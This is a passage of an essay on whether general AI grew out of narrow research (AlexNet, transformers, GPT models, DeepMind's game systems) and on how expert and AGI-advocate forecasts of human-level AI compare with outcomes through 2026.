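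Extra money would have been more useful in small amounts, spread over many ideas. Newell's attempt to build a teachable system failed, but it cost little by comparison, and companies used the rule language it produced for years. A few dozen more projects of that size might have produced similar tools, and perhaps a better way for machines to learn. But they would still have run on computers that Moravec thought were hundreds of thousands of times too slow.

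## Whether general AI came out of narrow research

By 2012 no direct attempt to build general AI had come close. In 2026 people use a single model to write software, answer questions about fluid flow and help prove theorems. Much of its design comes from programs that researchers built to label photographs and translate German. Mainstream researchers and AGI advocates were each partly right in their predictions about how narrow work would relate to general AI.

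### Two predictions

Mainstream researchers who hoped for human-level AI mostly expected solved subproblems to add up once somebody connected them, as in Brachman's plan. AGI advocates doubted that the parts would ever fit together. Goertzel's version of this view, which he named the "core AGI hypothesis" in 2014, is that building a system with broad scope and a strong ability to generalise is "at bottom qualitatively different" from building a narrower one. He says most people in the community around the AGI conferences assumed some form of it.

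Dreyfus thought the mainstream view rested on the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Mitchell (2021) restated the fallacy as the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so any improvement in a program counts as progress towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards a Moon landing. Mitchell's examples included GPT-3, which people had called a step towards general intelligence.

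In Dreyfus's warning, a monkey that climbs a tree gets a little closer to the Moon, but climbing taller trees won't take it much further. The comparison fits a narrow program if its method doesn't work on other problems. Deep Blue's method mostly didn't, though DeepMind's programmers reused the idea of searching a tree of moves in AlphaGo. A program's score on its own task doesn't show whether its method will carry over, so people who remember Dreyfus's warning can wrongly dismiss a narrow result that turns out to matter a great deal.

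### Photographs and translation

In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a contest to identify objects in photographs. Their entry, AlexNet, was a neural network with eight layers of adjustable connections. Allowed five guesses per photograph, it was wrong about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the best rival. The team had trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

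Sutskever had expected large networks to work since 2010, when the researcher James Martens trained a ten-layer network all at once instead of preparing its layers separately. His reason, given in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ilya Sutskever* episode, was that brain cells are slow. If a cell needs about a hundredth of a second to fire, a brain can get through only about ten steps in a tenth of a second, which is roughly how long people take to recognise an object. A ten-layer network also works in ten steps, so it ought to be able to recognise the object too, if somebody can find the right connections. This argument covers only what people can do at a glance, and gives no reason to expect a network to do tasks that take people much longer.

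AlexNet was a narrow system that could only sort images into 1,000 categories. But its makers had not written rules for recognising each category, and within two years other researchers had retrained small parts of networks built for the same ImageNet contest and got good results on different vision problems. This was still far from general intelligence, but researchers had not been able to reuse as much from the chess computer Deep Blue.

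In 2017 eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, published the transformer, a network for translating between languages. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and tended to lose information about words from far back. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, using a method called attention. University researchers had introduced attention in 2014, also for translation.

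Winograd's sentence about the committee that refused a group a permit "because they feared violence" can illustrate how attention works. When the network processes "they", it scores each of the other words for relevance. If "committee" scores 3, "group" 1 and "permit" 0, the network raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. It then mixes its information about the three words in those proportions and uses the result to update its information about "they". The network learns to produce the scores during training, by adjusting its connections whenever a translation comes out badly, so nobody has to write them by hand.

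Transformers also suit graphics chips, which do many calculations at once. The Google researchers trained their best model in three and a half days on eight chips, and it beat every published result for translating English into German. Their main aim was better translation, but in the same month several of them described a single network that could translate, caption pictures and recognise speech, though not as well as the best specialised networks.

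### The companies that wanted general intelligence

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence", with money from private investors such as Peter Thiel. Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind focused on games, where a program can learn by trial and error and the score shows whether it is improving. Its researchers used the same network design and settings for 49 old Atari video games, and the programs did about as well as a human tester on more than half of them. But the researchers had to train a separate copy for each game, and a copy that had learned one game couldn't play the others.

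DeepMind's later systems followed the same pattern. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor learned entirely by playing against itself, and DeepMind then used the same technique for chess and shogi, a similar Japanese game. In 2019 AlphaStar beat top professionals at StarCraft II, a fast war game in which players can't see most of what their opponent is doing. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, points out that AlphaStar could at first play only one of the game's three sides, and only on maps it had trained on, although even weak human players have no trouble with a new map. So DeepMind, which aimed to build general AI, spent much of its first decade building narrow systems with increasingly general methods.

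OpenAI began in December 2015 with a similar aim. Popular Science's *New ‘OpenAI’ Artificial Intelligence Group Formed By Elon Musk, Peter Thiel* described this aim as making AI less narrow, since a machine of the time could identify people or answer questions, but not both. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) agreed with Dreyfus about the past. People had hoped solving chess would lead to human-level intelligence, but the solution turned out to be "much less general" than that. However, OpenAI also predicted that researchers would "keep whittling away" at the limits of narrow systems, perhaps until they could match people at virtually every intellectual task. This prediction is very close to the continuum Dreyfus considered a fallacy, and it contradicts Goertzel's core AGI hypothesis.

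OpenAI's backers, who included Thiel, Elon Musk and Amazon's cloud-computing business, pledged $1 billion. The founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years, so they believed in general AI before they bet heavily on scale. They made Sutskever, who had just left Google, their research director. The company spent much of its early effort on games, as DeepMind did, and on a robot hand.

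OpenAI's successful approach began in 2018, when Alec Radford and a few colleagues trained part of a transformer to predict the next word in ordinary text. The network gives a probability to every possible next word. Its error is 1 bit if it gave the correct word a probability of 1 in 2, and 3 bits if it gave it 1 in 8. Training adjusts the network's connections to reduce the average error. Nobody has to label the text, so almost any text can be used, and a network that predicts well over all kinds of text has to learn some grammar, facts and reasoning.

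With GPT-2, in 2019, the aim of the research became general. Radford and his colleagues wrote that existing systems were narrow experts, and that they wanted general ones that wouldn't need a new set of labelled examples for each task. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion connections and learned from about 8 million web pages. When they put "TL;DR", an internet abbreviation that often comes before a summary, after an article, the model would try to summarise it.

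In January 2020, researchers mostly from OpenAI reported that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls predictably as the network grows. If data and computing power are plentiful, the error is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of connections. A network ten times larger therefore has about 16% less error, and GPT-3, which is about 117 times larger than GPT-2, should have about 30% less. OpenAI could estimate how much a bigger model would improve before paying for it, which Lenat had never been able to do for the next million entries in Cyc. But the formula covers only next-word prediction, and nobody could use it to work out which new abilities the model would have.

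Given a few worked examples, GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, though nobody had set out to train it to do arithmetic. Specialised systems still did better at many tasks. On one well-known set of language tests, GPT-3 scored about 72 out of 100, while the best network trained specially for those tests scored 89. A machine with a little of every childhood ability would likewise have lost to specialised programs in the 1990s. A team that wanted only the top score would have had little reason to build GPT-3. OpenAI built it because its researchers cared more about how many things a single model could do.

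Google's BERT, released in 2018, was also a transformer that learned from unlabelled text. It set records on eleven language tasks, but people had to train a separate copy for each one. In 2019 another Google team trained one transformer on many tasks together by giving it every task as text and having it answer in text. Mainstream researchers were therefore probably heading for general models anyway, and OpenAI's belief in general AI may have made such models arrive a few years sooner.

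The bet on scale also changed how OpenAI raised money. In 2019 its leaders set up a company that could take investment, because they no longer thought donations would be enough, and Microsoft put in $1 billion.

### Instructions and reasoning

GPT-3 continued the text it was given. A person who typed a question might get an answer, or might get a list of similar questions. In 2021 Google researchers took about 60 datasets that other people had built for narrow language programs and rewrote the examples as instructions. A model trained on them became better at following instructions for kinds of task that the researchers had left out of its training. The mainstream prediction came true literally in this case, since years of work on separate subproblems had become training data for one general system.

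OpenAI hired about 40 people to write good answers and to rank answers written by its models. People preferred the answers of a small model trained with these examples and rankings to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

Developers next trained models to reason at length by writing out their working before they answer. The training strengthens the habits that lead to correct answers. It requires problems whose answers a computer can check, so developers relied heavily on mathematics and programming. In 2024, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, solved 74 per cent of the problems on an American qualifying examination for the mathematics olympiad, while the company's earlier GPT-4o had solved about 12 per cent. The training resembles the trial-and-error learning that DeepMind had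 used for games, so the research on narrow game-playing systems did prove useful.

| Step | What people were trying to build | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012 | A better classifier of photographs | Canadian research funders |
| The transformer, 2017 | A better translator | Google |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3, 2019–20 | One model for many language tasks | OpenAI's donors, then Microsoft and other investors |
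| Training on instructions, 2021–22 | A general model that does what users ask | Google, and OpenAI's investors |
| Training on reasoning, 2024–25 | A general model that can solve hard problems | OpenAI's investors, and the hedge fund behind the Chinese company DeepSeek |

### What general models can do in December 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

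A proof of that length is useful only if people can be sure that it proves the right statement. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed this within a day. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several separately written checking programs accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Rubinstein (2026) also checked all 175,187 files and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

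Alpöge did much of the work, guiding Claude towards a promising combination of ideas before it got ahead of him near the end. The proof therefore shows what a general model can do when working with an expert.

People played a smaller part in the search for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a proof, also in Lean, that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), the company used 10,000 AI agents, copies of a model that work with little supervision. They took 88 hours, and OpenAI had set them to work on every open Millennium Prize problem.

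The agents' independence is disputed. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the programmer Willison (2026) recounts that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had worked with Alpöge on related problems for almost a year, and that Buckmaster says OpenAI started only after hearing news of their work. Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI's model had been trained on drafts the pair had typed into the company's coding tool. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve for the idea, but not whether the proof is correct.

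Two sets of physics tests measure breadth better. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in fields from fluid flow to black holes. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less, and the researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run its own programs, got 98 per cent right at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Without web search it got 92 per cent. A narrow system, by definition, would have needed people to rework it for each new field.

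However, the problems were well posed, and known techniques were enough to solve them. Chandra and colleagues write that agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, where much of the skill lies in choosing the right question and turning it into a calculation.

*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested more of that skill. Physicists turned 56 of their own research projects into tasks and gave an AI agent roughly what a supervisor would tell a new team member at the start. The agent had to read the literature, choose a method, do the work and write a paper. To pass, it had to get the numbers right and meet every requirement the physicists considered essential. Each model tried every task three times, and none passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. The physicists who read GPT-6 Astra's attempts mostly blamed its failures on loose reasoning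 and a lack of expert intuition, and seldom on a lack of knowledge.

The original projects took their contributors about 270 days each on average, so passing even a quarter of the attempts is remarkable. But that pass rate also shows that a model can have more knowledge of physics than any physicist and still be unreliable at research.

### Who was right about the route

Mainstream researchers can fairly claim that the components of general AI came from narrow work. Mitchell describes the machine learning of the 1990s and 2000s as aimed at specific tasks, yet that field produced AlexNet and the transformer. Fixed tests also helped, because a drop in the error rate from 26 to 15 per cent on unseen photographs persuaded doubters faster than any theory of mind could have. The AGI conferences, by contrast, contributed little that anyone uses. In Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big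 Tech Innovation Is Over*, an interview conducted after GPT-5's release, Goertzel said that the community had no amazing products to show and that its meetings five years earlier had featured almost no practical demonstrations.

But solutions to subproblems did not combine in the way Brachman had hoped. GPT-3 used one method to do the work of grammar programs, translators and stores of facts, instead of connecting them. Much of the specialised machinery that language researchers had built went out of use. Later work built on earlier methods, chips and data, but not on most of the finished programs. What happened was closer to Wang's proposal to extend a single technique step by step than to Brachman's plan, although the technique was not Wang's.

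AGI advocates can also point to the people who made the models general. Legg, himself an AGI advocate, co-founded DeepMind, and OpenAI's researchers pursued breadth when specialised systems were still winning on the usual tests. Aiming directly at general intelligence worked once there were methods to scale up. The advocates' other main claim, that general AI would need a fundamentally different kind of design, has held up much less well. The teams that succeeded expected to reach general AI by improving narrow methods.

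That claim could lead to bad forecasts. In July 2020, two months after GPT-3 appeared, Goertzel predicted that deep neural networks would soon run out of steam. In the same interview, as Mind Matters reports, he said that OpenAI and DeepMind were wasting their resources on "intellectual dead ends", and that the main obstacles to his own design were money and computing infrastructure. Hinton made a forecast that November that has held up far better. He said in an interview, reposted by Slashdot, that deep learning was going to be able to do everything, given larger networks, more data and some new ideas.

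Goertzel wrote in 2015 that nobody had shown how neural networks without built-in symbols could do abstract reasoning or complex language processing, but in 2023 he conceded that part of this was no longer true. *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, a blog post about his later plans, lists neural networks as one of the three approaches he now combines. He still argued in 2023 that incremental improvements to language models would not lead to human-level AI with any realistic amount of computing power, partly because the models were poor at multi-step reasoning, an objection that AI systems' mathematical work in 2026 has largely answered.

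Goertzel's more interesting argument is that language models are still narrow, though over a very wide area. They can do the kinds of task that people had already put on the internet, while people keep inventing new kinds. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not on the internet in 2023, but Goertzel could answer that other proofs were, so the task was within the models' range even though the solution was new. If so, his argument still holds, but it no longer helps much in predicting what the models will be unable to do, because most paid work also consists of familiar kinds of task.

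His stronger point, made in the later interview, was that the products were no longer pure neural networks, because companies had already connected language models to proof checkers, programming tools and stores of retrieved text. He thought the remaining question was whether the language model would make up 80 per cent or 20 per cent of a future AGI. His description of the products fits the evidence well. Lean, which checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is a narrow tool built on exact logic, and GPT-6 Astra wrote and ran programs to do its physics. Wang's picture of general intelligence as a pair of hands that picks up the right tool describes these agents quite accurately.

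Goertzel also complained that large companies keep improving what already sells. His example was predictive coding, a different way to train neural networks that might let them keep learning piece by piece. He said no large company was trying to scale it up. He also said that neural networks had benefited from years of investment in software for graphics chips, while rival designs had nothing comparable. This is a reason to doubt that language models were the only possible route to general AI, but it isn't evidence that another route would have been faster. Goertzel agreed that any design needs a good deal of computing power.

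Wang objects to calling these systems AGI. In the February 2026 update of his guide, he writes that the media and large companies have led many people to treat "AGI" and "large language model" as the same thing, and that these people don't know other interpretations and approaches exist. He does include ChatGPT among his representative AGI projects, but leaves out AlphaGo because its makers did not clearly aim it at AGI. He also warns that people often say a system has an ability after seeing only one instance of it. The physics results support this warning, since a model that gets 98 per cent of set calculations right fails most attempts at whole projects.

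Wang's standard is continued learning from experience. A language model can learn from examples during a conversation, but its connections normally don't change after training, and its developers make lasting improvements by training it further or building a new one. The most important part of general intelligence is therefore still missing by his standard. If the standard is instead what a system can do without people reworking it for each task, general AI has largely arrived, and it was built with narrow methods by people who wanted something general.

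## Whose forecasts held up

Forecasts are the most direct test of whether the sceptics were biased, because a biased forecaster should keep making errors in the same direction. Most pollsters who asked about general AI wanted to know when machines would be able to do most or all human jobs. No system can do that yet, partly because so many jobs involve manual work, so it's too early to say how accurate a forecast of 2040 or 2060 is. But we can now check some shorter-term forecasts, and the polls also show how much AGI advocates and mainstream researchers disagreed.

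### Polls before deep learning

In 1972 Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build a system with adult human intelligence. The median answer was fifty years. According to AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), fewer than a third expected such a system by 1992, almost another third chose 2022, and the rest expected it later.

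Michie's respondents were not wildly optimistic, even though Lighthill had not yet published his report. This counts against the view that researchers swung from wild optimism to excessive caution after the first AI winter. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* does find that six public predictions from before 1980 all gave dates less than thirty years away. But people who publish predictions often have something exciting to say, and Simon was probably never typical of his colleagues.

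The next informative poll was at AI@50, the July 2006 meeting at Dartmouth College that marked the field's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning "and every other aspect of human intelligence". They did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained the counts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Of the 123 people who voted, 50 said it would take more than fifty years, another 50 said it would never happen, and 23 expected it within fifty years.

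This may be weaker evidence than it looks that many researchers thought general AI impossible. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports a warning that many of the voters were probably students, and that some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness. Answers to another question that day support the second point. When the organisers asked how soon people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, only 14 per cent answered "never".

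AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz, also brought together a panel of leading researchers to look at the subject in 2008 and 2009. The panel met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Its members were generally sceptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves far beyond human ability. They gave no date for human-level AI, and someone who doubts an explosion could still expect human-level AI quite soon.

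A month later, 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington answered a much longer questionnaire. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that all but four were doing AI research. Their median dates for a machine that could pass the Turing test were 2020 for a 10 per cent chance, 2040 for 50 per cent and 2075 for 90 per cent, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. They gave a 50 per cent chance of a machine passing a third-grade school exam, meant for nine-year-olds, by 2030, and of one doing Nobel-quality science by 2045.

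The school examination has turned out to be much easier than they expected. By 2023, language models were passing examinations meant for adults. One participant had predicted that advances in language processing might produce a program that passed the examination without being as intelligent as the child.

They also underestimated how much money would matter. When Goertzel and colleagues asked them to imagine AGI research receiving $100 billion a year, their predicted dates moved by only a few years. Several thought that so much money might slow the work by drawing scholars into administration. They were probably sincere, since they would have benefited from the funding. But they expected the breakthroughs to come from the theories of a few dedicated people, whereas OpenAI later needed billions of dollars to scale up existing methods.

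### AGI researchers and mainstream researchers in the same poll

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups for the years by which there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They invited 549 people and 170 answered.

| Group | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
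|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |

The AGI researchers expected human-level machines ten years sooner than the most-cited authors did. That gap is small for two groups who supposedly thought each other deluded, and it suggests that timing was not their main disagreement. A researcher who expects general AI in 2050 has almost as much reason to work on it as one who expects it in 2040. If the most-cited authors still worked on other things, they probably doubted that direct work would help, or preferred what they were doing.

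But 71 of the 100 most-cited authors did not answer, and people who thought the subject absurd may have been the most likely to refuse. Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused, writing that "any discussion of imminent super-intelligence is misguided" and calling the questionnaire a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, 17 of them from the most-cited group, and got three more answers. Two of these came from the most-cited group, and both were earlier than its median. This is slight evidence that sceptics were not more likely to refuse, but two answers are too few to show what the non-respondents thought.

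The poll also came after AlexNet had won its contest, and the most-cited authors might have given later dates in 1995.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research would contribute most, and people could choose several. Cognitive science came first, with 48 per cent, followed by integrated cognitive architectures and methods learned from neuroscience, with 42 per cent each. Neural networks got 40 per cent, faster hardware 37 and large datasets 36. The groups differed significantly only on simulating a whole brain, which 46 per cent of the AGI researchers and none of the most-cited authors chose. So the AGI researchers, who had thought about the question most, were no better than the other groups at picking out the combination of networks, hardware and data that worked.

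### Polls since 2016

Müller and Bostrom's overall median was also 2040. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, objected that the largest group in the poll came from AGI conferences and that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. He put the same question to 200 authors from two major AI conferences, whose median date for an even chance was 2061, and to 101 robotics experts, whose median was 2065. He also asked 548 readers of a news website, and their median was 2039, almost the same as the AGI researchers'.

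Walsh mentions an earlier attempt to correct Müller and Bostrom. In March 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked 193 Fellows of AAAI when they thought people would achieve superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty answered, including Hinton and Brooks. None chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose ten to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years and 25 per cent chose never. Ten years have now passed without superintelligence, so the Fellows were right about that period. But superintelligence is a higher standard than general AI, and "more than 25 years" has no upper limit.

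The largest series of polls began in 2016, when Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to all 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 352 who replied gave very different dates for machines doing every task and for machines doing every job. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task by about 2061.

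The answers depended more on where researchers came from than on how experienced they were. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave an even chance within 30 years, while those who took it in North America gave an even chance within 74 years. This 44-year gap is far larger than the one between AGI researchers and the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Nothing in the published evidence about AI would justify a difference that large, so some of these researchers must have been relying on something else.

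Seniority, on the other hand, made no significant difference. If memories of the AI winters had made researchers pessimistic, the more senior ones should have given later dates. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the median respondent had been in the field for just six years and few can have worked through the collapse of 1987. But it is one of the few tests of the explanation that anyone has run.

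Grace and colleagues also found that people gave earlier dates when asked for the year the chance would reach 50 per cent than when asked for the chance in a given year. After allowing for other differences, the wording changed the waiting time by about 30 per cent. The two questions are logically equivalent, so a ten-year gap between polls may come from the wording alone.

Machine-learning researchers' forecasts hardly changed for several years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in late 2019 they gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. A small group who had also answered in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076, though this could easily be due to chance. In a survey conducted in 2022, the date was again 2060. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey the date moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047, and the date for machines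 being able to do every job moved 48 years earlier.

ChatGPT, which anyone could try, came out between those two surveys. Researchers had kept roughly the same forecast date through AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and changed it after ChatGPT's release. They may have been slow to take in the earlier evidence, but they did respond to the later evidence, which researchers determined to dismiss general AI would not have done.

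The newest panel did not give an earlier date, although it was asked a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the top tenth of professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050. This implies only a 40 per cent chance overall by 2050, so the experts' even-odds date was later, at roughly 2057.

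| Year of poll | Who answered | What machines would have to do | Median or even-odds year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Computer scientists in or near AI | Show adult human intelligence | 2022 |
| 2009 | AGI conference participants | Pass a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2012 | AGI conference participants | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2013 | Most-cited AI authors | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2050 |
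| 2016 | Machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2017 | AI conference authors | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 |
| 2019 | Machine-learning authors | Every task, or almost every task, that people can do | 2060 |
| 2022 | Machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI and machine-learning authors | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
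| 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Beat top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

In 2025, AAAI asked researchers about methods instead of dates. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio, who helped write the paper against AGI as a research goal, takes this as a reason to doubt that AGI is near, but that doesn't follow, because someone who doubts scaling could still expect a new method next year. The forecast will also be hard to score, because companies have made models larger while also training them to reason and connecting them to proof checkers, and people can disagree about whether that is still scaling up the approaches of early 2025.

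In the same survey, 77 per cent preferred to give priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits "over the direct pursuit of AGI". Even after companies had made AGI a common aim, therefore, most researchers still had reservations about pursuing it directly, though by then they may have been more concerned about the dangers than the difficulty.

### What people said in public

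Published predictions go back further than regular polls. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, of which 95 implied a date for human-level AI. These most often put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that forecasters expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, as people sometimes joke.

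Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had apparently used a column for whether a prediction rested on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Brooks and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had sometimes given arguments and sometimes not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

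Armstrong sorted the predictions by the kind of person who had made them. Among AGI researchers, 54 per cent of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent among other AI researchers. The familiar claim that AI is about twenty years away was therefore about twice as common among AGI researchers. Only 8 per cent of their predictions were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 23 per cent of other AI researchers'.

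AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives median dates from an edited version of the same collection. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. These figures are rough because the predictions were made over more than a decade, and only 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers.

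AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that the eighteen-year gap probably arises in part because optimists about AGI are more likely to work on it, and that optimism also draws people into AI as a whole, though less strongly. AI researchers would then be too optimistic compared with equally well-informed outsiders, which is the opposite of the bias that AGI advocates accused them of. But AGI researchers also knew more about AGI, and the figures don't show how much of the gap comes from knowledge and how much from optimism. The gap may be wider here than in Müller and Bostrom's poll because people who announce a date in public tend to hold stronger views than people who answer a poll.

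### Individual forecasts

On 31 December 2011 Legg wrote that his forecast for human-level AI was unchanged. It was a lopsided probability curve with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025. He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned, that could also solve simple problems it had not met before.

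At the end of 2019, researchers had separate programs that had learned each of these abilities, but no single system had them all. In May 2022 DeepMind, Legg's company, published Gato, a single network that played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It came more than two years late and did not process sound. The forecast was still impressively close, given that it was made before AlexNet, when few people thought such a system worth discussing.

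Legg's forecast for human-level AI is still open. In December 2025 he again gave an even chance by 2028 of "minimal AGI", which he defines as a system that can do the sorts of cognitive task that people typically can. He had kept nearly the same date for fourteen years while general models became much more capable. But his forecast was less precise than his curve suggests. If the curve starts from the day he posted it, it gives a 90 per cent chance by about 2036, but in an interview around the time he posted it, he put the 90 per cent date at 2050.

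An accurate forecast is less impressive when it is one of many. With enough AGI advocates naming dates, some were bound to come close, and people tend to forget the ones who missed. Legg deserves more credit than a lucky guesser because he gave probabilities in advance and didn't change his date when it became inconvenient.

Kurzweil's prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 already looks good for an easy version of the test. In a University of California, San Diego experiment published in 2025, judges talked to a person and to GPT-4.5 for five minutes and mistook the program for the person 73 per cent of the time. The AGI-09 researchers had been told to consider an hour-long conversation, because chatbots might use tricks to pass a five-minute test. Kurzweil has bet $10,000 on a version with much longer interviews. It is too early to judge his prediction of a singularity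 in 2045.

The sceptics who told Lighthill they expected no general-purpose program in the twentieth century were right, and Simon was wrong. Later sceptics have a more mixed record. The economist Robin Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own specialities had moved towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. About half said between 5 and 10 per cent. At 10 per cent every twenty years, reaching human level would take 200 years. Hanson was right to ask people about the past, which they knew, but the calculation assumes steady progress. Over the next ten years, several specialities, including language processing, advanced much further than that rate implied.

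The panellist who told Yudkowsky in 2017 that no program would get 80 or 90 per cent of Winograd's pronoun puzzles right within two years was narrowly correct. A language model had reached 90 per cent by the end of 2019. On New Year's Day 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions, including one that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. That prediction still stands, and language models have done little to provide the kind of intelligence it describes. Dreyfus gave no date, so nobody can judge his forecast right or wrong.

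### Did experts underestimate recent progress?

In 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when AI would reach 32 particular milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later checked the forecasts whose outcomes were known. The researchers had been too early on six and too late on six, as unbiased forecasters should be. The only result outside the range they were 90 per cent sure of was AI's failure to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which they had expected it to do by about 2019.

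Their forecasts about mathematics have since proved less accurate. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition, an American university contest, in about 2050. In late 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, on which the best student scored 90. They did not expect AI to routinely choose and prove publishable theorems until about 2060. General models now prove much harder results than most mathematicians ever will, though people still choose most of the problems.

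Other studies have also found that forecasters underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* mentions a September 2025 paper in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting many kinds of events, both predicted too little progress on three benchmarks: MATH (problems from mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). Most of the superforecasters had no career in AI to protect and no memory of an AI winter, so neither self-interest nor such memories can explain why they made the same mistake as the experts.

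The institute's newer panel has been too cautious as well. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they gave a 20 per cent chance of such help by 2030. AI gave such help in 2026. Spread evenly over the five years from 2026 to 2030, their 20 per cent works out at about 4 per cent for the first year. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is biased, but this one was in the same direction as the others.

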